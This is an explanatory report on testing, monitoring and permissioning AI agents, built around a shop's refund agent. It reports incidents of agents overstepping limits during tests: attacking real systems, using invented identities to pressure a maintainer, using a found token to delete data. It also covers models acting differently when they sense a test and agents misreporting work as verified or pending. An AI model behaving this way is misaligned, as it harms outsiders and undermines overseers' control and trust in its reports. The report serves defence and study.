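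A scenario test can make better use of 300 runs than a trial on ordinary requests. If the warehouse system is down for 2% of requests, 300 ordinary requests will include about six outages. If the shop instead simulates an outage in all 300 runs and sees no violation, the upper bound on the violation rate during outages is 1%. Outages affect 20 of the shop's 1,000 daily requests, so they would lead to at most 0.2 violations a day.

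All of this assumes that the runs are independent. The shop could also get 300 runs by repeating 30 different requests ten times each, but agents tend to behave similarly when they repeat a task. If the agent always handled the same request the same way, the shop would have only 30 independent results and an upper bound of 9.5%. Runs can also influence each other directly. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an AISI test in July 2026 in which an agent left accounts and files online that agents in later runs found and used.

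### When the test differs from the work

The calculation also holds only if the test runs are a fair sample of the agent's real runs. No number of simulated outages will show what the agent does when two customers share an order number. Suppose such unforeseen situations make up 2% of requests and the agent handles half of them wrongly. The shop would then have ten failures a day even if the agent had passed every test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in OpenAI's own alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

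Incidents and near misses are a good source of new scenarios. AISI concluded this after its September exercise, but added that testers also have to find failures that no earlier model has shown, which it called an open problem. The shop's supervisor could also review a random sample of real refunds during the first weeks, which would catch at least some situations nobody thought to test.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test. In April 2026, AISI put an agent running OpenClaw in an isolated environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and inferred who one of its operators was. A shop's test could be easier to recognise, particularly if every customer is named "Test Customer" and every order has the same date.

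A model that suspects it is being tested may follow the rules more carefully than usual, which makes it look safer than it is, or it may take risks because it believes nothing is at stake, so it is hard to predict which way the result is biased. Sophos, a security company, describes three Claude models that behaved differently after tests mistakenly put them in contact with real systems. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after realising that it had reached live systems. Mythos 5 reasoned that it was on the open internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A newer internal model concluded that the target was real and stopped. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra result, though it considers similar behaviour possible outside a simulation.

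Testers can compare runs in which the model's reasoning mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't. If violations are equally common in both groups, awareness of being tested probably matters less. But a model can suspect a test without writing that down, so realistic records are the better precaution.

### Damage caused by tests

The contact with real systems that Sophos describes happened in tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude models compromised three outside organisations. In one case, according to Sophos, a malicious package that a model published in a public software registry reached 15 systems. A later review by Anthropic covers four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside company. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic used Claude to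 search 9.2 million transcripts for further cases and found none of similar or greater severity.

A small oversight can lead a model to target a real system during a simulated test. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity tests, describes a fictional business whose name turned out to match a real internet domain. The instructions gave the model addresses inside the simulation, and it stayed there in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful it tried to get into the real domain.

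AISI, by contrast, had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. In its July test, seven models attempted a hacking exercise in a total of 122 runs. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The developers' filters against misuse were off.

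In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. The activity lasted from 25 July until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. AISI then ended all the runs within an hour.

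AISI attributes part of this to its own test design. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the permitted scope. But some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI also says it never specifically told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders. OpenAI points out that the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. Both can be true, because an agent given a list of permitted targets still has to infer that it must leave everyone else alone.

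Agents have also reached outsiders' systems during tests of other subjects. *Our latest work*, a list of publications from the AI-progress research organisation Epoch AI, includes an incident report from November 2026. Agents attempted exploits on Epoch's website during another organisation's alignment evaluation. The report covers three events in October involving the company Trajectory Labs.

While Jha and colleagues were preparing their experiment, an agent could not find a file on a researcher's website, so it went through that person's other public files. One contained questions about biological weapons from a known safety benchmark. OpenAI's systems blocked the account, and university administrators and campus security became involved. The team removed the website from the study and, for the main experiment, copied the personal pages into the test environment.

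Since July, AISI has been adding finer controls on network access, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. The shop can take simpler precautions. It should remove every live payment key from the test machine, because the PocketOS agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task. It should also make sure that invented email addresses cannot belong to anyone.

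Mistakes in setting up tests will still happen. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that both models started a later AISI exercise further inside the simulated network than AISI intended because of a configuration error, so the exercise did not show whether they could have broken in from outside. But AISI had run it without internet access, so the extra access led only to other parts of the simulation.

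## How does one error spread through a run or a group of agents?

An error can do much of its damage after an agent makes it, when later steps or other agents rely on it or when it enters stored records. This is called error propagation. How far the error spreads depends on who uses the wrong information and whether anyone checks it against another source. Scenario tests usually cover only what one agent does in one run, so they can miss this later damage.

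### From a misread code to a kettle that isn't there

Suppose again that the warehouse's code "R" now means "return requested", while the refund agent still reads it as "received". A customer asks for a refund on a $60 kettle that is still in her kitchen. The error moves through the run in four stages:

1. Context: the agent looks up the return, and the harness adds the code "R" to the prompt. The model writes "goods received" in its notes.
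2. Plan: since the goods have apparently arrived, the agent decides to look for an earlier refund and then pay.
3. Action: it finds no earlier refund and pays $60.
4. Stored fact: it writes "goods received, $60 refunded" in the refund log.

The agent makes only one mistake, in the first stage. Each later step follows correctly from the one before, so someone who reviewed only the plan or the payment would find nothing wrong. The log entry is more dangerous than the note because it outlasts the run and leaves out the code, so a later reader can't tell that it rests on an interpretation.

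Every night a second agent reads the refund log and puts returned goods back on sale. It accepts the entry "goods received" without checking and adds a kettle to the stock count, so the shop's website sells a kettle the shop doesn't have. If a clerk compares the log with the stock count, they match, because the agent updated the count from the log. Correcting the refund agent's notes would not correct the log, and neither correction would cancel the sale.

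*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded run from a simulated software company that went wrong in a similar way. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", then sent the question to a different colleague. It then acted as if it had asked Alex and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, although two of its observations showed what had happened.

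### The arithmetic of many steps

In the simplest model of a long run, every step has the same chance e of an error, and the steps are independent. For n steps:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each of 20 steps independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in the run is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%. If a check after each step immediately catches and corrects 80% of errors, the chance of an uncorrected error falls to 0.2% per step and 1 − 0.998²⁰, or 3.9%, per run. At 1,000 runs a day, that would mean about 39 runs with an uncorrected error instead of 182.

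This is a useful first estimate, but real agents depart from its assumptions in several ways. For example, steps often fail for a shared reason. If the only source of error is a fault in the warehouse data that occurs in 1% of runs and spoils all 20 steps, then 1% of runs contain an error instead of 18.2%, but every step in those runs is wrong.

Shared causes of failure also make a second check less useful. Two independent checks that each catch 80% of errors together catch 96%, which lowers the 3.9% left after one check to 0.8%. If the second check misses exactly the errors that the first one missed, the figure stays at 3.9%.

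An error can also make further errors more likely. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's accuracy fell after researchers put wrong answers into its history. They also cite a study in which GPT-4, working as a coding agent, eventually made a successful edit 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The second result is weaker evidence because hard tasks produce more failed edits whether or not one failure causes the next.

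Self-correction limits the spread of errors, but the simple model includes it only when a check catches the error at once. Wang and colleagues illustrate its importance with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% have not failed. At that rate, five out of six errors are corrected before they cause a failure. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that an organisation can gain as much from correcting errors faster as from making fewer of them.

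In the 18.2% figure, a misspelt greeting and a payment to the wrong customer each count as one error. How much harm an error does depends mostly on what the wrong information is used for. A wrong surname does little harm if it appears only in an email, but a lot if the agent uses it to find the order.

### Tracing 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks, to see how errors spread. A Claude model read each run in full and filled in a detailed form that identified the origin (the earliest mistake whose consequences reached the final failure), each hop (a point where the run reused the mistaken information) and the symptom (usually a wrong final answer). The model had to link every step it named to a place in the run's record so that a reader could check it.

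The median distance between an error's origin and its symptom was five hops, with a range of two to eight. Errors tended to enter early. In the 88 runs from the larger of two public collections, the median origin came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the symptom was 67% of the run's length. Often, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which then acted on it. In 42% of the 95 runs, the error began with a wrong decision made with adequate information, and in 26% it began with something an agent had made up, such as a lookup it never performed.

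In 68 of the runs (72%), evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure. Agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

In 34 runs, agents retried, made a new plan or responded in some other way, but no response fully removed the error. Typically a new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. This result was almost inevitable because the collection included only failed runs. If an agent had fully removed the error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out.

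We can't calculate how often agents correct errors from failures alone, just as we can't calculate a rate from a collection of incidents. If agents picked up a false belief in 1,000 runs and corrected it in 900, the 100 failures would look the same as if only 100 runs had contained a false belief and agents had corrected none.

Wang and colleagues also had the model judge which controls could have intervened in each run. A control counted only if it could detect the error and reach the information the error affected. The table shows the six controls that qualified most often.

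| Control | Runs where it could have intervened | Runs where it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the available evidence | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| A statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the outside system before acting | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| A rule for ending runs that make no progress | 38 (40%) | 14 |
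| Recording the source of every stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |

Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the error came from the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it.

These are judgements about records, and nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. Wang and colleagues report no general human check of the model's forms, but the larger collection allows a partial check because people had already marked the decisive mistake in each run. The model placed the origin within one step of that mark in 59% of the 88 runs. The two can differ because people marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, which can come later than the origin. In 11 runs the model put the origin after the mark, and the researchers checked those by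 hand. A more serious limit for a shop is that none of these errors spread into an outside system, so the study provides no evidence about payments or sales.

An error can also start outside the agents. In 26 of the collection's 58 runs of a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who labelled the collection blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25, so anyone tracing an error should check the harness's log before blaming an agent.

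### Why a second agent may not help

A second agent may often miss the first one's mistakes, even though it could in principle catch them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) explains why. The report, written for the research organisation Gradient Institute, covers groups of agents under one organisation's control.

In an example from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent at a manufacturer misreads a bar chart and reports demand for 105,000 units instead of 10,500. A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units at premium prices, a planning agent rearranges the factory around the delivery, and a logistics agent books trucks and warehouse space. Each of the last three does its job properly with the number it receives. Reid and colleagues argue that agents typically accept such input uncritically, where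 a human colleague might question a tenfold jump. The example is invented, and they don't measure how often this happens. As a simple precaution, ordinary software could compare an order with last year's and hold it if it is ten times larger.

An error can also arise when two agents understand a message differently. In another of their examples, an agent that manages an electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. An agent that writes public announcements thinks the problem is fixed and tells residents to use power normally, which overloads the substation. Both agents acted reasonably on their own understanding of the word. A message that stated how much load the substation could carry would have been less likely to be misread.

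Having more agents look at a question gives little protection if they share a weakness. Reid and colleagues describe five fraud-detection agents built from the same model. A new type of fraud uses wording that this model misclassifies, so all five miss it, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from conformity, in which agents influence one another. One agent states a mistake confidently, the others go along with it, and each agreement puts more pressure on the rest. An organisation can reduce conformity by having agents answer before they see each other's answers. This wouldn't help the fraud detectors, which would each make the same mistake independently. Using different models may help, though they often share training data.

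Experimental evidence suggests that an error does more damage when agents receive it from a shared source. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted factual errors into six arrangements of cooperating agents, using three Qwen models. When all the agents that read the shared input received the error, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. Part of the gap is due to more agents receiving the error. Even so, the other agents seem to have limited the damage from one misinformed agent fairly well, and could do much less when they had all read the same false statement.

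The refund agent and the stock agent read different records, but both depend on the meaning of one warehouse code, so a mistake about that code could affect both.

### Predicting how far an error will travel

Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how an error would affect a group's final answer by measuring how each agent responds to errors. They call their model Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA). They ran each question twice, with and without an inserted error, and kept everything else the same. Another language model, the observer, compared the two versions of every agent's input and output. It scored the difference from 0 to 1 for factual errors, invented content, faithfulness to sources and relevance to the task.

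REPA uses these variables:

- z is the difference at the point where the error enters the system.
- f collects the differences that reach an agent, both from the original error and from the outputs of earlier agents.
- x_in is the resulting difference in the agent's whole input.
- x_out is the difference in its output.
- A describes how strongly f changes the agent's input.
- M describes how strongly a change in its input changes its output.

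For each agent:

x_in = A × f

x_out = M × x_in

z and each x are lists of four numbers, one for each scale, and A and M are tables of coefficients (matrices). Yu and colleagues estimated the coefficients from pairs of runs, then applied them agent by agent to new questions, using only z and the order in which the agents worked.

This example uses a single scale and invented numbers. The warehouse error has size z = 0.5. All of it reaches the refund agent (A = 1), and 90% of that passes into the log entry (M = 0.9), so the difference in the log entry is 0.45. The log is only part of what the stock agent reads (A = 0.5), so the difference in its input is 0.225. Of that, 80% passes into the stock count (M = 0.8), a difference of 0.18. If the error could also reach the stock count by another route, REPA would add the two effects.

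REPA was good at ranking the test conditions by the size of the effect. Yu and colleagues compared predicted and measured effects and got rank correlations of 0.84, 0.85 and 0.83 for the three models, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The best of three simpler methods, which went straight from the initial error to the final answer, got 0.58, 0.46 and 0.36. REPA was only slightly better than that method at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. An error that large is bigger than the predicted effect of 0.18 in the stock count. An organisation could therefore use REPA to decide which of two arrangements is more vulnerable, but not to forecast its losses.

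REPA also predicts how much the content changes, not how likely the task is to fail. Its measurements depend on the observer model. Yu and colleagues compared their observer with two other models and found good agreement on factual errors and weaker agreement on invented content, but they note that this check does not validate the scores used for the prediction results.

A related calculation can help find where an error began. In the kettle case, the stock count is wrong even though the stock agent works normally, so looking for the agent with the worst output can lead to the wrong one. The calculation subtracts the part of each agent's decline that earlier agents explain, then picks the agent with the most left over. In a test with one agent disabled, it found that agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for choosing the agent with the largest change. However, the disabled agent gave a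 placeholder instead of an answer, and a misread code would be harder to find.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, measured propagation differently and got a more encouraging result. They had chains of two or three models answer questions on ten topics, and each model received the question and all earlier answers. They split each answer into claims and scored how poorly the evidence supported them. Their amplification factor is the last answer's score divided by the first answer's score, so a value below 1 means errors shrank along the chain. It was 0.837 for chains of two models and 0.645 for chains of three.

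They also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened another 19.4%, preserved the error in 21.3% and amplified it in 7.3%. This suggests that agents don't usually accept each other's mistakes, at least when their task is to improve an earlier answer. By contrast, nothing prompts a stock agent to question the log it reads to update a count.

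Some of the improvement came from removing content. The next agent deleted the claim in 11.4% of cases, and in 3.8% it distorted or removed a correct claim. Factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769, while the score for unsupported claims improved.

The amplification factor also reflects both correction and differences between the models. In the main experiment, each model's average score matches the average for one position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always came first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The last answers may have been better partly because LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, the final score ranged from 0.263 with LLaMA last to 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. Even 0.338 is better than the 0.418 GPT-5.3 averaged when it came first, so the chain probably helped, but by less than the factor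 of 0.645 suggests.

If the shop wants to know what happens after one false "goods received", REPA is the closer fit because it compares runs with and without that error. The amplification factor is more useful for deciding whether to add a reviewing agent, as long as the shop also measures how much correct information the reviewer removes.

### Drawing a dependency map

An organisation can find many of these routes without modelling, by listing who relies on what. Reid and colleagues recommend breaking a workflow into its parts to find the dependencies between agents and the single points of failure, which are parts whose job nothing else can do if they fail. The table does this for the shop, with a purchasing agent added.

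| Who relies on the information | What it reads | Where that came from | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Warehouse code | Warehouse system | Pays the customer and writes to the log |
| Stock agent | Refund log | Refund agent | Puts the item back on sale |
| Purchasing agent | Stock count | Stock agent | Orders fewer kettles from the supplier |

Tracing the last column back to its source shows that one warehouse code can affect a payment, a sale and a supplier order. It also shows that comparing the stock count with the refund log, or looking up the warehouse code again, would make the mistake look correct. The courier's delivery record is a better check because it doesn't depend on the code.

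The best place for a check is usually just before a consequential action, where it can catch mistakes from all the steps that led up to it. In the simple model, 18.2% of runs contain an error. One check before the payment that catches 80% of those runs would leave 3.6%, slightly less than the 3.9% that remains with a check after every step. A late check may catch fewer than 80%, though, since by then the misreading looks like an established fact. It also can't prevent harm from anything the agent did earlier. The shop could therefore require a matching delivery record before each payment, and have the stock agent wait for a scan from the warehouse shelf before putting an item on sale.

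A second way to get the facts can also help. Wang and colleagues cite a study that inserted faults into messages between agents. Systems in which agents communicated as equals still completed 53% of tasks, because the correct information could arrive another way, while chains and hierarchies completed about 3%. If the stock agent can read the warehouse's shelf scans directly, it no longer depends entirely on the refund log.

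Each stored fact should include its source. An entry such as "warehouse code R, read at 14:02, taken to mean received" is clumsier than "goods received", but anyone who learns that the code has changed can search for it, correct every entry that depended on it, and isolate the agents still using it.

To test the map, the shop can insert a known error and follow it. In a test environment, it could give 100 orders a false "received" status and run the whole chain, then repeat the runs with the true status. Suppose the delivery check stops 80 of the false returns. The refund agent pays for the other 20, which would cost $1,200, and the stock agent puts 18 of those kettles on sale. The delivery check is working about as well as planned, but the stock agent let through most of the errors that reached it, so the shelf scan needs attention next.

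Some of the inserted errors should be plausible. In a test that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked reasonable. The shop should also test each error first in the warehouse system that everything depends on and then in a single log entry, because Yu and colleagues found that shared errors did far more damage.

Reid and colleagues suggest two measurements for such a test: the total cost of one wrong figure, and the time a manager needs to trace the problem back to it. Tracing time matters because the agents keep working while the manager searches. If the search takes two hours and the shop's 1,000 daily runs are spread evenly over the day, the refund agent will misread the code in up to 83 more requests before anyone corrects it.

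## Which permissions should an agent hold?

When the refund agent misreads a warehouse code, its permissions determine how large each wrong refund can be and how many it can issue before someone finds the error. The shop's $200 limit is still only an instruction in the prompt, which the model may not follow. If the payment service rejects refunds above $200, a larger refund fails regardless of the model's output.

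The check works only if every payment has to go through it. Suppose the shop builds the limit into the agent's refund tool but leaves the payment key in a file the agent can read. The agent can then bypass the tool, much as the PocketOS agent used a token it had found. Jarmak describes a similar problem with command-line programs. Telling an agent not to use a program's delete option doesn't prevent the agent from using it, and blocking the whole program also blocks harmless reads. The system that carries out the operation should therefore enforce the limit.

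Security specialists recommend least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a task needs, for only as long as it needs them. In December 2025, OWASP, a community project that publishes security guidance, released a list of the ten main risks of agentic applications, with input from more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). Two of the risks concern excess access. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes "tool misuse and exploitation" as the misuse of legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excess privilege or poisoned inputs, and "identity and privilege abuse" as agents unintentionally reusing, escalating or leaking access they have inherited. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes the second risk more as an attack, in which someone exploits inherited credentials or delegated trust. The same broad credential makes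 both the accident and the attack possible. The list reflects expert judgement and doesn't measure how often either happens.

### Turning the procedure into permissions

The shop can work through its refund procedure and ask what each step requires. The table gives one possible result.

| Limit | What the agent may do | What the system rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Work on the order named in the customer's request | A refund of order 4471 when the request concerns 4417 |
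| Operation | Read records, refund a payment, add a line to the log | Issuing a voucher, changing payment settings, deleting log entries |
| Amount | Refund up to $200 per order, counting earlier refunds | A $340 refund without a supervisor's approval |
| Destination | Pay the original card and write to the email address on the order | Any other card or address |
| Duration | Act for 15 minutes after the run begins | A payment by a stalled run that resumes the next morning |
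| Right to delegate | Ask one helper to send the confirmation email | A payment by the helper, or a helper of its own |

These limits stop three of the five types of departure from the refund procedure: acting on the wrong target, adding a voucher and continuing past the $200 stop. The resource limit works only if ordinary software takes the order number from the customer's request. If the agent supplies the number, it can request permission for the wrong order.

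To prevent skipped or reordered steps, a permission needs a condition as well as a limit. Before paying a refund, the system can check the warehouse record and look for any earlier refund itself, and refuse if either check fails. It can also write the log entry. Much of the procedure then runs as a fixed script, while the agent still reads the customer's message, works out the request and handles unusual cases. The script can also be wrong. If its programmer thinks "R" still means "received", it will approve the same bad refunds as the agent did.

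Many platforms don't offer limits this fine. Jarmak suggests putting a narrower service in front of them. The shop could write a small refund service that holds the payment key, accepts an order number and an amount, applies the limits and passes on only valid requests. The agent never receives the key. The refund service can also set the permissions for each run automatically, which partly answers Kanchi's objection that organisations can't keep permissions up to date when assignments change by the hour.

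### What spending limits change

Without new limits, the agent could lose $3 million before the shop stops it. An enforced limit of $200 on each refund cuts that to $120,000. If the refund service also has a daily budget of $10,000, it refuses every payment after fifty $200 refunds, which the agent could issue in two and a half minutes.

| Enforced limits | Most the agent can lose in 30 minutes |
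|---|---|
| $5,000 per refund | $3,000,000 |
| $200 per order | $120,000 |
| $200 per order and $10,000 a day | $10,000 |

All runs have to share one budget. If ten runs happen at once and each has its own budget, the real limit is $100,000. A budget that resets at midnight also allows $20,000 in an incident that starts at 11:45 pm, so a rolling 24-hour limit is safer.

A budget can also block legitimate refunds. If nearly all of the shop's 1,000 daily requests are valid and the average refund is $60, the shop needs to pay out about $60,000 a day, but a $10,000 budget covers only about 166 refunds. Raising the budget to $60,000 would raise the possible loss to the same amount. The shop could instead keep the $10,000 budget and have a supervisor review the payments each time it runs out before releasing another $10,000. That means about five releases on an ordinary day, and the agent can lose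 no more than $10,000 between reviews.

The agent can still make small wrongful refunds. If it refunds 20 kettles a day that customers never returned, at $60 each, the shop loses $1,200 a day, or $438,000 a year, without the agent reaching any limit. The conditions on each payment and regular checks of a sample of refunds can reduce that loss.

### Credentials, identities and backups

A credential, such as a password, key or token, identifies who is making a request to a system. Each credential has a scope (what its holder can do) and a lifetime (how long it works). Abdelwahab describes a newer way to connect agents to Railway that limits both. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the agent uses short-lived tokens that nobody has to store on disk.

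A short lifetime makes a forgotten credential harmless sooner. If the PocketOS token had expired after the domain work it was made for, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it. But expiry doesn't limit what an agent can do with a token that is still valid, and the deletion took only nine seconds, so even a short-lived token could have allowed it. Predefined tools also leave a risk, because an agent can use a permitted tool on the wrong project. Abdelwahab's claim that the new connection's predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is therefore too strong.

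Jarmak recommends that an agent's everyday identity be read-only. When the agent needs to change something, it asks for a second credential that covers one operation on one target and expires after the call. An agent that investigates a failed software release, for example, can read the logs and settings and propose going back to an earlier version. If a person or a separate policy check approves, the agent receives permission only to restore that version of that service.

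An agent should also have its own identity, not an employee's. Amazon's Kiro agent had the same permissions as the engineer who used it, so nobody could restrict the agent without restricting the engineer. If the refund agent uses the manager's login, the payment records will list the agent's refunds under the manager's name, and disabling the login in an emergency will lock the manager out. With a separate identity, the shop can disable only the agent and search for everything it did.

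That search requires a log, and many users don't keep one. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 53% said they restricted what their agents could access, but only 20% said they logged or audited the agents' actions.

Backups need stricter separation because they exist to survive mistakes in the main system. Jarmak argues that no credential available to the agent should be able to delete, rewrite or replace a backup, or shorten how long the system keeps it. That last permission is easy to overlook, but setting the storage period to zero days can have the same effect as deletion. The agent may still need to check when the last backup ran, which it can do on a read-only monitoring page. In the shop, the agent can add to the refund log, while a separate account that it cannot use makes the nightly copy.

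### Passing authority to another agent

An agent that delegates part of its task to a helper often passes on its own access too. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prevents a helper from receiving more authority than the agent that created it. The system starts with a root grant, a record of what the user has authorized for one task. A trusted program called the adapter creates this record, and in the prototype it does so from templates. The grant specifies its holder and purpose, the types of data the holder may move, the operations the holder may perform, the destinations it may use and how many further levels of delegation it may create. It also records whether someone has revoked the grant.

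When an agent creates a helper, it requests a child grant. DelegateGuard issues one only if the parent grant is still active and all of these conditions hold:

- purpose of child is the same as, or part of, purpose of parent
- data types of child ⊆ data types of parent
- operations of child ⊆ operations of parent
- destinations of child ⊆ destinations of parent
- delegation depth of child < delegation depth of parent

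The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. A helper's authority can therefore be narrower than its parent's but never wider. For the shop, the two grants might look like this.

| Part of the grant | Refund agent (root grant) | Email helper (child grant) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | refund/4417 | refund/4417/email |
| Data types | Order, warehouse record, contact details | Order, contact details |
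| Operations | Read, pay, write to log, send, delegate | Send |
| Destinations | Payment service, refund log, customer | Customer |
| Further delegation | One level | None |

A separate program, the monitor, checks every proposed action against the stored grants. It confirms that the right agent is using the grant, that the purpose, operation, data and destination all fall within it, and that nobody has revoked it or any grant above it. If the helper tries to pay a refund, the monitor blocks the payment because the helper's grant doesn't include "pay". If the supervisor cancels the refund of order 4417, the helper loses its authority too, even if it is waiting in a queue and runs an hour later. The monitor doesn't read the agent's reasons, so a persuasive explanation can't change the result.

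Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the DelegateGuard monitor on five kinds of office work, including contract summaries, code reviews and customer records. An attacker planted text instructing agents to send data outside the task, create a helper with wider access or act after a cancellation. The monitor blocked all 45 violations and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. As the researchers acknowledge, this mainly shows that the monitor follows its own rules, because each violation involved something the grant excluded.

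In other tests of such a check, two small open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, and the monitor blocked every proposal. Stronger models would probably refuse more often, but the monitor's decision wouldn't depend on whether they did. In longer runs, where one of the small models could try again after being blocked, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in nine with it. In the matching runs without an attack, all the legitimate tasks still succeeded.

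The nine leaks all occurred in code reviews, where the agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor of this kind can't prevent such leaks. It doesn't check what a message contains, so if it permits a harmless comment, it must also permit one that contains a secret. Refunds have a similar problem. A check that covers only the operation, amount and destination can't distinguish a refund for a returned kettle from a refund for one the customer still has.

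DelegateGuard's advantage over simpler methods is narrower than these results suggest. In a set of 26 attacks, most of which tried to stay within an agent's authority, three leaked data past DelegateGuard and three got past a plain list of permitted destinations. A filter that searched outgoing messages for the secret data stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks. DelegateGuard blocked all ten further cases in which an agent acted after a cancellation or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination, while the list blocked none. An organisation whose agents don't delegate may get most of the benefit from the list alone.

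The guarantee also depends on the root grant. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside destination to the grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor worked as before. When they left out the permission to send data, the monitor blocked all 45 legitimate actions. The system assumes that data keeps its correct type as agents rework it and that every action goes through the monitor, so agents must have no other route to the network.

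The prototype has no expiry times, and a grant has no field for amounts, so the shop would have to add both. All the violations came from an attacker's text, but the monitor doesn't consider what prompted an action, so it would block the same action if an agent thought of it unprompted. The tests are weaker evidence of how often the monitor would obstruct honest work, because each task had only one legitimate destination.

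### When a person should approve

An agent should get a person's approval before taking some actions, mainly those that are hard to undo, large, or likely to affect outsiders. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that requests should show whether the organisation could recover from an action, and should include a stronger warning or require a second confirmation if recovery would be difficult. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of the developers they surveyed wanted an agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when its instructions were ambiguous.

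The number of requests also matters. If the shop's supervisor spent 30 seconds approving each of the 1,000 daily refunds, the work would take more than eight hours. About 1,000 requests a year, or roughly three a day, exceed $200. If the supervisor reviews only those and the five daily budget releases, they have about eight decisions a day and can spend several minutes on each.

The evidence suggests that people who face frequent requests stop examining them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% if only the other 3% were bad. A study that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. Researchers had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with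 a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated check called auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the setting alone doesn't easily explain the decline within sessions, which also fits reports from elsewhere. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session.

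Even among developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The survey relied on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, but its results don't support the idea that warnings and training will fix the problem.

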